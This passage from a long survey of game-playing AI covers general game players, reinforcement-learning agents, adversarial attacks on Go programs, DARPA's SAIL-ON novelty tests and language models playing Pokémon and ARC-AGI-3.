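Although A has the better record, the program tries B next because it has less evidence about B. If B loses that game, its score drops to 0.704 and A's rises slightly to 0.707, so the program returns to A. If B wins, the program keeps testing it. When time runs out, the program typically plays the move it has tried most often, which is usually A unless B starts winning consistently.

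Random games can be badly misleading on their own. Suppose a move leaves the opponent with ten replies, of which nine lose at once and one wins. A random opponent will find the winning reply only one time in ten, so the move looks excellent, but a good opponent will always find it. Tree search corrects this by applying the same rule to the opponent's replies, scored from the opponent's side. The program soon plays most of its trial games through the winning reply, and the value of the original move falls. Méhat and Cazenave add that, once the program has explored the whole tree, its choice converges on the one minimax would make. In a large game it runs out of time long before that, and it may miss a rare winning reply many moves ahead.

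The success of random play did not end the search for other methods. In 2016 WoodStock won the last Stanford competition with a method based on constraints, which treats the rules as conditions that a solution has to meet. The public had been able to buy a program that accepted new rules since 1998, when Jeff Mallett and Mark Lefler launched Zillions of Games. It came with more than 300 games and puzzles and let users write their own.

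### Video games without the rule book

The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, tested agents on small arcade-style games that the entrants had not seen. Its organisers wrote the games in a description language but did not show the descriptions to the agents. In the original planning contest, an agent received the positions of the objects on the screen, the score and a simulator, which let it try out a sequence of actions on a copy of the current game and see what happened. It had about 40 milliseconds to choose each action in the real game.

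*Regular Boardgames* objects that this partly contradicts the original idea of general game playing, because an agent that never sees the rules cannot work out a strategy by analysing them. The arrangement puts the agent closer to the position of a person at an unfamiliar arcade machine. Unlike that person, though, the agent can copy the game and walk into a monster in the copy to see whether it is dangerous, without affecting the real game.

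Even a perfect simulator helps less in games where a reward comes only after a long series of correct actions. A few dozen milliseconds of simulation will usually end before any reward appears, so every action looks equally good.

### What the programs still received

*General Board Game Concepts* describes general game playing as a necessary step towards artificial general intelligence, because agents in the real world have to deal with unpredictable and novel situations. In the competitions, one unaltered program could play games that its author had never seen, which Samuel's checkers program could not do. But the new games came in a much more helpful form than new situations in the real world do.

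The Stanford players received complete and correct rules, and the video-game agents in the planning contest received a correct simulator. In both cases, the organisers defined what counted as winning. Each game also began with a new description or a fresh start, which signalled to the programs that the game was new.

Suppose a Stanford player has the rules of checkers, and the club then makes capturing optional without sending a new description. When an opponent declines a capture, the player's logic still implies that the move is illegal. Its random trial games also follow the old rules, so simulating thousands more will only refine its estimates for the wrong game. Unlike Samuel's program, a general player could use the corrected rule as soon as it had one, but it had no method for working out the correction from its opponent's moves, an ability that only an unannounced change tests.

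| System | What changed? | Did the designer foresee the kind of change? | Who or what adapted? | Did it carry over to another task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitrat's program | The rules of the board game | Yes, within two-player games on rectangular boards | The program, using a description that a person wrote | Yes, to other games it could describe |
| Metagamer | Pieces, boards and goals | Yes, within one class of chess-like games | The program, by analysing the rules | Yes, to new games in the class |
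| Eurisko, 1982 | The rules for designing fleets and fighting battles | Not the particular changes | Lenat and the program, in unknown shares | Yes, to the revised game; other subjects needed new concepts from Lenat |
| Stanford competition players | The whole game | Yes, within the rule language | The program, by inference and search | Yes, to other games in the language |
| General Video Game AI planning agents | The whole game, with its rules hidden | Yes, within the organisers' game format | The agent, by testing actions in a simulator | Yes, to other games in that format |

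## Trained game players and tests with unannounced changes, 2013–2023

General game players needed either the rules of a game or a simulator to try moves in. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the London company DeepMind described a program that learned seven Atari video games without either, from the screen's pixels and the score. It used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely.

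Over the next ten years, this kind of training produced programs that beat champions at Go and the team game Dota 2. Meanwhile, other researchers began changing games after training to see how much of the skill remained.

### One method for many Atari games

DeepMind's program, the deep Q-network (DQN), took in the last four frames from the screen. For each joystick action, it estimated how many points it would eventually collect if it took that action now and the best actions afterwards. It usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acted at random so that it kept trying alternatives.

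Training moved each estimate towards a target that the program calculated one step later:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next situation)

The constant γ was 0.99, which made later points count for slightly less. Suppose the network's estimate for "left" is 2.0. Moving left earns 1 point, and the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so the estimate for "left" goes up. Samuel's checkers program had also corrected an earlier score with a later one, but it used only its own scores, whereas DQN's target included points awarded by the game.

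In 2015 Mnih's team reported results for DQN on 49 Atari games, using the same design and settings for all. On 29 of them, DQN reached more than three-quarters of a professional tester's score after about 38 days' worth of play per game. By 2020 a successor, Agent57, had beaten the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set.

Researchers still had to train a separate network for each game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, distinguish a learning method that works on many tasks from a trained agent that copes with variations of its own task. High Atari scores are evidence of a general method but only weak evidence that a trained agent can cope with variations, because researchers usually trained and tested each agent on exactly the same game.

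### A moved paddle and a moved coin

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained agents on the standard game and then tested them on altered versions without further training. One version put the paddle in a different position, another added a wall in the middle of the screen, and a third was a juggling task. In all three, objects moved as before and rewards came from the same sources.

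Kansky and colleagues compared a standard deep-learning agent with their own program, which learned small rules of cause and effect. One such rule might be that a ball moving down onto the paddle will next move up. The program chose its actions by working backwards from a reward through the rules that could produce it. A rule about the ball and paddle applies wherever the paddle is, so the program did not have to relearn how to play when the paddle was moved. They report that their program learned faster and transferred better than the standard agent.

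Their program also had more help. A separate vision system picked out the objects for it, and its learning procedure worked only if the same situation always led to the same result. The team that designed the program also chose the altered games.

Researchers can also prepare an agent for variation by training it in more varied environments. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts on the far left and must reach a coin on the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. A computer generates each level from a number, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

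In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the far right end, and then moved the coin. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same rewards during training, so nothing had taught the agents which one was the goal. Training on thousands of varied levels had prepared them for new obstacles, but not for a coin in a new place.

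### OpenAI Five and a game that kept changing

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. The game's publisher, Valve, regularly changes the heroes, items and map. OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five to play the game, mostly against itself. The training lasted from June 2018 to April 2019, so the game changed during it.

Christopher Berner and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they dealt with changes to the game in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Starting again after each change would have wasted months of training, so they edited the trained network by hand, which they called surgery. If a new version of the game includes a quantity that the network has never received, the engineers add an input for it and set all the weights leading from that input to zero. At first the network plays exactly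 as before, because the new input is multiplied by zero. Further training can then change those weights if the new information helps.

Changes to the game could disrupt the network's play, so the engineers could introduce them gradually by raising the share of training games that used the new version. Retraining then adjusted the network's strategy, but people had first noticed each change, decided what input the network needed and rewritten the connections. They also wrote fixed scripts for some decisions, such as which items a hero buys.

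OpenAI Five lost two exhibition games of Dota 2 against professionals in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. These matches used only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes.

The engineers performed more than 20 surgeries in ten months. They later spent two months training a new network from scratch on the final version of the game, and it won 98% of its games against the old one. However, retraining for two months after each of 20 changes would have taken more than three years.

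### A ring of stones that beat Go programs

An unfamiliar opponent could defeat some of the strongest Go programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the free program KataGo later became stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateur players could beat the new program.

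In Go, a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program let KataGo build a ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

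KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, so its training opponents misjudged rings too and were unlikely to exploit the error. Its network also didn't change during play, so it could lose to the same trick indefinitely. Holder and colleagues cite these attacks as an example of open-world change. They note that a sudden run of losses helps a program detect such an attack, but that finding a response is much harder because the program has so little experience of it.

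Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training new attackers against each:

| Defence | Games won by the best new attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked well against known attacks, but none stopped the new attackers. Most of the new attacks were further variations on the ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what generally puts a ring in danger.

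### An agent that learned to experiment

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), which DeepMind designed to work out new rules within a few attempts, without retraining.

AdA moved around simulated three-dimensional rooms containing simple objects. Each task had a goal, such as getting one object next to another, and rules about what happened when objects touched. For example, a pyramid and a sphere might turn into a cube. Some of these rules were hidden, so AdA had to discover them by bringing objects together.

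DeepMind's agent, AdA, had several trials at each task. The room reset between trials, but AdA kept its memory of earlier ones. Training rewarded it for its results across the trials, so an experiment that used up time in one trial could improve its results in the next. DeepMind also selected training tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability.

After training, the weights in AdA's network stayed fixed, and only its memory changed. DeepMind tested it on hand-designed tasks that were not in its training. It improved over a handful of trials, about as quickly as human players. Unlike KataGo and OpenAI Five, AdA could adapt while it was running.

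DeepMind counted more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks for AdA, but all of them used the same small set of actions and the same kinds of objects and rules. Each task's rules also stayed the same from one trial to the next, so AdA had no practice at noticing that a rule it had worked out no longer held. As the coin in CoinRun showed, an agent can fail when something that stayed fixed in training changes, however varied the training was otherwise.

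### SAIL-ON's firewall

DeepMind had designed both AdA's training and its tests. From 2019 to 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) separated these jobs in a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Ten teams designed agents, and six others designed the changes and ran the tests. A firewall kept the agents' designers from learning which changes were coming.

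The programme divided novelty into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

| Type | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of the agent's own |
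| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier version of the list, with "rules" in place of "environment". The examples vary greatly in difficulty. A program that ignores the clock can play a slow opponent without modification, while one with a fixed eight-by-eight board cannot represent an extra column. By the end of the programme, each agent had to face all eight types in three domains and in a military one. The domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds and a version of Minecraft.

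### A Monopoly tournament with a hidden change

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025), written while SAIL-ON was still running, describes the Monopoly tests. An agent played a series of games against three opponents that followed fixed strategies. In a series of 40, for example, the first nine games might use the normal rules, and a change would then apply from the tenth game to the last. The agent's designers did not know what the change would be or when it would begin. The agent had to signal when it detected something new, and it was not allowed to stop and retrain.

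Small changes could alter the best strategy in ways that are easy to miss. In Monopoly, a player who owns all the properties of one colour can build on them and charge much higher rents. Boardwalk and Park Place, the most expensive properties, are the only two of their colour. If Boardwalk gets a colour of its own, its owner can build there without buying Park Place. An agent that doesn't notice the change can still play legally, but it misses a valuable opportunity.

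Adding a third die makes it impossible to land on Park Place and Boardwalk in consecutive turns. Boardwalk is two squares beyond Park Place, so a player with two dice can go from one to the other by rolling two ones, but the lowest roll with three dice is three. More generally, Kejriwal and Thomas point out that extra dice reduce the income from a colour group, while the railroads remain valuable.

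A demonstration of another change turned every property green except Boardwalk and Park Place. If two of the non-adaptive players each owned one of those two properties, they usually kept offering trades that neither would accept. Each also collected $200 per trip round the board, so the game tended to go on forever.

The evaluators used about 45 to 50 changes and kept the generator for the real tests private. But they had to rely partly on good faith, because an agent might detect a change from a quirk in the software's messages rather than from the game. They also ran each agent beforehand to check it would not crash, and occasionally released past changes to help the teams improve.

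### Two measures of recovery

SAIL-ON compared each adapting agent with a baseline, a strong agent for the same task with no means of handling novelty. One of its two main measures was novelty reaction performance (NRP), and the other was performance task improvement (PTI):

NRP = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

PTI = agent's performance after the change / (agent's + baseline's performance after it)

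Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the adapting agent wins 60% after it. NRP is 60/80 = 0.75, so the adapting agent has reached three-quarters of the baseline's original level. PTI is 60/(60 + 30) = 0.67, so the adapting agent accounts for two-thirds of the two agents' combined performance after the change. A PTI of 0.5 would mean the two performed equally well.

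The two measures have to be read together. If the change is so severe that the baseline wins 2% of games and the agent wins 6%, PTI is a high 0.75, but NRP is only 0.075. Neither formula includes the agent's performance before the change, so in the first example an agent that fell from 95% to 60% would get the same scores as one that had never won more than 60%. The evaluators therefore also recorded performance over time. They calculated both measures for the first tenth of the games after the change, and PTI for the last tenth as well, which helped to distinguish slow learning from immediate resilience.

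A trial counted as a correct detection only if the agent reported novelty after the change and not before, so an agent that reported novelty in every game would score badly.

### An agent that checked the house rules

Georgia Tech researchers built one of the agents tested on Monopoly. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) contrasts the agent's task with earlier work that trained DeepMind's AlphaZero on nine variants of chess. AlphaZero's trainers chose the variants, so the program never had to detect that the rules had changed.

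The Monopoly agent stored what it had learned as a network of linked facts, such as that Baltic Avenue costs $80, and rules, such as that a roll of five from there leads to Vermont Avenue. After every step it compared the game with these records and treated any new link, missing link or changed value as a novelty. Dice and cards were harder to check because an unusual result might be luck, so the agent had to collect enough results to conclude that the odds had changed.

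A separate team at the University of Southern California invented the changes for the detection test. The agent detected 73.8% of them and raised no false alarms. Its win rate did not always drop when it missed a change, so some of the missed changes may not have required a different strategy.

To test recovery, Peng and colleagues chose their own changes, such as raising the price of some properties to $1,499 or cutting their rent to zero. Before the change, the agent won about 48% of its games against a player with hand-written strategies. Its win rate fell to about 25% after the change, then recovered to about 50% with retraining. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent without the stored facts recovered to the same level, but more slowly. Both agents could retrain outside the game they were playing, which SAIL-ON's rules did not allow, so this test is weaker evidence than the detection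 result.

### Learning that a key no longer works

The same group went further with WorldCloner, which Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*. The system combined a neural network that chose actions with a list of readable rules that predicted the results of those actions. In one test, it had to cross a small grid and pass through a door that a yellow key unlocked. After it had learned to do this, the researchers changed the lock so that only a blue key worked.

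WorldCloner learned its rules from the observed effects of each action. For example, a rule for moving forward at first covered only the square where the agent had tried it. When moving forward had the same effect on another square, the program widened the rule to cover the squares in between. If the agent then hit a wall inside that area, the program split the rule to exclude the square where the move had failed.

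It handled the changed lock as follows:

1. The agent carried the yellow key to the door and tried to unlock it. Its rules predicted that the door would unlock, but nothing happened.
2. After two failed predictions in a row, the program declared a novelty and resumed learning.
3. It deleted the old rule about the yellow key and recorded that unlocking the door with that key had no effect.
4. It used the corrected rules to simulate further attempts, and trained its network on a mixture of 60% real experience and 40% simulated experience. Going to the door with the yellow key gradually lost its appeal, so the agent explored more.
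5. When it eventually tried the blue key and the door opened, it added a rule for that key. Simulated practice with the new rule then helped the network learn the new route.

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and DreamerV2, which learns a neural model of its environment and trains entirely on simulated experience. They also tested changes to a pool of lava beside the shortest route to the goal. The table gives the number of real steps each agent needed after the change to come close to its final performance, averaged over three runs:

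| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner beat PPO every time. DreamerV2 learned about the new key in just over half as many real steps as WorldCloner, but it needed 382 million network updates, compared with WorldCloner's 1.6 million.

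WorldCloner could correct its rule about the yellow key after a couple of failures, but it took nearly a million steps to change its behaviour reliably, because the network that chose its actions learned by gradual trial and error. That is still a very large number of steps for such a small problem, since a person would probably try the other key at once.

DreamerV2's failure with the safe lava resembles that of Shannon's mouse, which kept to its old route when someone opened a shortcut. The long way round still worked, so DreamerV2 never stepped on the lava, and its model kept predicting that doing so would be harmful. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compared exploration methods on a similar change, and some of them never found the shortcut either. An agent can discover such an opportunity only if it sometimes departs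 from a plan that works, which wastes time when there is nothing to find.

These tests had no firewall, since the grid came from *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), and the NovGrid and WorldCloner teams had several members in common. The researchers assumed that the agent's possible actions, the form of its observations and its goal would stay the same. WorldCloner's rules used features supplied by the grid software, such as each object's colour and position. It could therefore learn that a lock now needed a key of a different colour, but not that the lock depended on something it had no feature for, such as the key's weight.

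### What SAIL-ON's evaluators learned

Holder and colleagues report that an agent's performance after a change did not directly depend on how accurately it had detected the change. Agents that never relied on the altered detail did not need to detect it, and others could in principle detect a problem quickly but have no way to fix it. Detection also takes time and computing power that an agent could use to improve its play.

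The teams also developed ways for agents to describe what had changed, but this did not significantly help them adapt. That seems to conflict with *When Successful Strategies Fail*, where language-model agents regained much of their lost performance when they were told about a change. SAIL-ON's descriptions may have been less useful. In its final phase, agents had to classify changes using the eight types, and the label "interactions" does not show a chess program that it will now lose a piece with each capture.

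Agents that could act had an advantage over systems that only classified images or activities. A game-playing agent can try an action and observe the result, whereas an image classifier usually needs a person to supply the correct label.

The firewall made the results more credible but harder to check, because outside reviewers could not see the hidden changes. The evaluators also found no clear way to predict how difficult a change would be. Success rates are therefore hard to compare, since one set of hidden changes may be easier than another.

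Reinforcement learning produced the decade's most famous game players, but it typically needed millions of attempts to learn. When Kejriwal and Thomas wrote their paper, they had evaluated three teams on Monopoly. Two of these did not use reinforcement learning and relied on techniques such as planning and reasoning about probabilities.

In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) applied eight changes to five kinds of physical problem in Angry Birds, including problems with rolling, falling and sliding objects. They designed the tasks so that an agent could not succeed by ignoring the change and reusing its old solution. Human players still did far better than any of the 11 agents, and the agents that did adapt usually adapted more slowly than people did.

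### Easier games in 2025

A weakness of many such tests is that a change may simply make the game harder. Blüml and colleagues avoided this by making Atari games easier. Their software altered values in the emulated console's memory during play. In Freeway, for instance, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars.

Their clearest example is Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier research had found that trained agents relied on this clue. In the altered version, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This would hardly trouble a person, but the agents played worse. Tools that show which parts of the screen influence a network had highlighted the ball and both paddles,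 so the agents had seemed to be following the game properly.

The team tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and all of them lost a significant part of their performance. Agents that worked from a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost the least, about 20%. IMPALA, an agent with a larger network, still scored above the expert human level on average.

In a separate study, 128 people learned one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People coped with the changes much better than the agents. But the researchers had picked variations that caused trouble for most agents, and people could learn while playing the altered version, whereas the agents' networks stayed fixed. The results are strong evidence that the agents had learned shortcuts, but they do not show how quickly the agents would have recovered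 if they had kept learning.

### The four questions for trained players

| System | What changed? | Did the designer foresee the kind of change? | Who or what adapted? | Did it carry over to another task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | The Atari game | Yes | Training produced a new network for each game | The method did; the trained networks did not |
| Schema Network | The layout of Breakout | Yes | The program, by planning with rules it had learned | Only to variations of Breakout |
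| OpenAI Five | Versions of Dota 2 | Partly; engineers responded to each version | Engineers and retraining | No |
| KataGo | The opponent's strategy | New opponents, yes; the ring attack, no | Developers, by retraining it, with limited success | No |
| AdA | Goals and hidden rules | Yes, within one family of tasks | The running agent, using its memory | Yes, to new tasks in that family |
| Georgia Tech's Monopoly agent | House rules | Another team hid the changes in the detection test | The agent detected changes; retraining restored its play | No |
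| WorldCloner | Keys and lava | Yes | The running agent, by revising rules and retraining itself | No |

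## Language models in games they had not seen, 2023–2026

DeepMind's AdA showed that an agent with fixed weights can still adapt through its memory. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, can do the same with text. Its weights normally stay fixed once people are using it, but new information in its context, which is all the text and images it receives at that moment, can change what it does next.

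Suppose a language model is playing at the checkers club on the evening capturing becomes optional. The harness puts the rules and the board into the context, and the model replies with a move. The harness plays that move, then adds the opponent's reply to the context. If the opponent declines a capture and the game goes on, the model has evidence of the new rule before its next move. It can write a note that capturing may be optional, decline a capture itself to check, and plan differently from then on.

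This kind of adaptation lasts only as long as the harness keeps the evidence. A long game soon exceeds the context's maximum length. The harness can then delete the oldest entries, have the model summarise them (developers call this compaction), or let the model save notes to read later. If the harness deletes the record of the declined capture and no note mentions it, the model will go back to the old rule.

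### Voyager's library of programs

Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built an early agent of this kind for Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. Their paper *Voyager* (2023) describes how the agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 without retraining it.

GPT-4 received a description of the agent's surroundings and belongings, proposed a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and wrote a short program to carry it out. The harness ran the program and returned the result, for instance that the agent did not have enough planks, and GPT-4 revised the program. Once a separate call to GPT-4 confirmed that the task was complete, the harness stored the program in a library for later programs to use.

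Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of this process, 3.3 times as many as the best earlier agent in the comparison. The researchers then started it with no items in a new Minecraft world and gave it four new tasks, such as making a diamond pickaxe. It completed all four using its library.

The competence carried over to a new Minecraft world, but not to a new game. People have written a great deal about Minecraft, and GPT-4 could already describe how to make a pickaxe. The harness also gave GPT-4 the names of nearby blocks as text, and its programs could use ready-made commands to find, walk to and mine blocks.

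### Pokémon with a notebook and a map

In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a 1996 adventure game. The model had screenshots, some data from the game's memory, a file for notes and a tool for walking to a chosen spot. It got much further than earlier Claude models, one of which had failed to leave the first house, but took days to find its way through one cave.

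Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the sister game, Pokémon Blue, in May 2025. Joel Zhang, an engineer with no connection to Google, had built its harness. The harness kept a text map of the places Gemini had explored and could run separate copies of Gemini instructed to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. Zhang changed the harness during this run, which took about 813 hours. A second run with an unchanging harness took about half as long.

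Zhang warned viewers not to use the two streams to compare the models. Gemini had a map, which makes it much harder to get lost in a cave, and Claude had no equivalent. Gemini's win is good evidence that a model with the right support can pursue a goal for weeks, but that support included tools Zhang added after seeing where the model struggled.

Knowing the game in advance could also be a disadvantage. While playing Pokémon Blue, Gemini spent many hours looking for tea to give to some guards. Players need the tea in the 2004 remake, but it does not exist in Pokémon Blue.

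By 2026 models needed much less help with Pokémon. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that started Pokémon Red and Emerald with no maps or ready-made tools and let the model write its own skills and instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished another version, Pokémon FireRed, from screenshots alone. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did the same. These results show clear progress in playing without special tools, but players had been describing the game online for decades.

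### The sceptics' case in early 2026

Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues wrote that if a language model faces a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure" (quoted in Popular Science, *Humans can still beat AI at video games*). They pointed out that designers fit games to human abilities and common sense, so people start a new game with years of relevant experience. One curiosity-driven learning program needed about four million key presses, or 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

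One proposed test would require a model to play and win the top 100 games on the online store Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them and in about the playing time a person needs. Its proposers wrote that researchers were nowhere near solving this problem and were not seriously trying to.

*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on 540 levels from 118 games in the format of the General Video Game AI competition. The model failed most of the levels, including small ones that are easy for people.

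In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on something closer to Togelius's proposal. They sampled 7,500 games from Steam and the App Store and selected 100 that were popular, had a measurable score and could be played within a few minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each, which automatic tests and human players helped correct. A new game took about 30 minutes to produce. The team kept 90% of the games private so that model developers could not train on them.

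In the study, 106 people each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models played the same games for the same amount of game time. Because the models were slow, the harness paused the game after each second of play while the model chose its actions for the next second. The models received a description of the game, recent screenshots and a scratchpad for notes.

The best model reached 8.5% of the typical human score. The researchers set the median human score in each game to 100, raised any model score below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. For example, a model that scores 1 on 35 games and 25 on the other 65 has an ordinary average of 16.6 but a geometric mean of 25<sup>0.65</sup>, or about 8. In the actual results, models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games, typically scored 10–30% of the human level on the rest,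 and beat the median person on a handful of easy ones.

The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, struggled most with games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules. However, two minutes is a short time to learn a game, and reflexes matter in many casual games. The models were also a generation or more behind those that played new games well later in 2026.

The claim of almost certain failure proved wrong within the year. In July OpenAI pointed to a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game is a sequel to a well-documented one, so the model had an advantage. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no such precedents, was a harder test. But its games are short puzzles, so even a perfect score would not meet Togelius's challenge of 100 commercial games.

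### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 sees

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. The two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used puzzles in which a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

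According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. The standard prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

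In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. A player who tries the keys will soon see both effects. It is harder to realise that the pattern in the top left corner is a target, and that the player can reproduce it by turning the container the right way before dipping it.

The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and avoided resemblances to existing games. They expected players to bring only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and bounce. Each game's first level is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine several mechanics. The team considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

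The benchmark has 135 games: 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models, and 55 are for a competition. During testing, the semi-private games have to pass through the systems of the companies that run the models. ARC Prize requires these companies not to retain the games, but acknowledges that some may leak over time.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them solved every level on their first attempt. The claim that "humans score 100%" refers to this rule, not to average performance. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games.

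### Counting actions

In a 2025 preview contest for ARC-AGI-3, the winning program, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen and concentrated on those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by searching until it came across a solution. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to reward understanding instead, so its score depends on how many actions a player takes, including experiments, but not on how much the player thinks.

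For each level, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes the people who completed it, ranks them by number of actions and uses roughly the middle one as the baseline. A level's score is then:

score = (baseline actions / player's actions)<sup>2</sup>

If the baseline for a level of cd82 is 20 actions, a model that spends 12 actions finding out what the keys do and 8 painting the target scores 100%. A model that takes 40 actions scores (20/40)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%. A model that takes 100 actions scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops official runs at that point, which is five times the baseline.

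A model can earn a little extra for beating the baseline, up to a maximum of 115% for a level according to the paper's text. However, the printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. The limit prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

Later levels count for more. In the paper's example, a game's five levels have weights of 1 to 5, which total 15. A model that matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and fails level 3 scores (1 × 100% + 2 × 25%)/15, or 10%. A model that completes four of the five levels cannot score more than 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it is. The final score is the average over all the games.

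Squaring the ratio and weighting the levels both make low scores look very low. With these weights, a score of 0.5% across 55 games is equivalent to completing the first level in about four games at the human baseline and nothing else.

### From under 1% to 30%

Published scores for the best models at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 differ. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 0.26% for frontier AI. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* listed the same score for GPT-5.4, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro highest at 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. In the April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper, Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, 0.50%.

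The scoring had changed in the meantime. BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3* gives the original formula, which capped each level's score at 100%. The change may account for some of the difference, but the paper does not explain why Opus's score doubled while GPT-5.4's fell to 0.20%. In all the versions, the models made very little progress.

The next models did no better. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their attempts and found that the models usually noticed what a key did but failed to work out how the game as a whole worked. By its fourth action in the game cd82, Opus had seen the container rotate, and by its sixth it had seen the paint appear, but it never connected the two.

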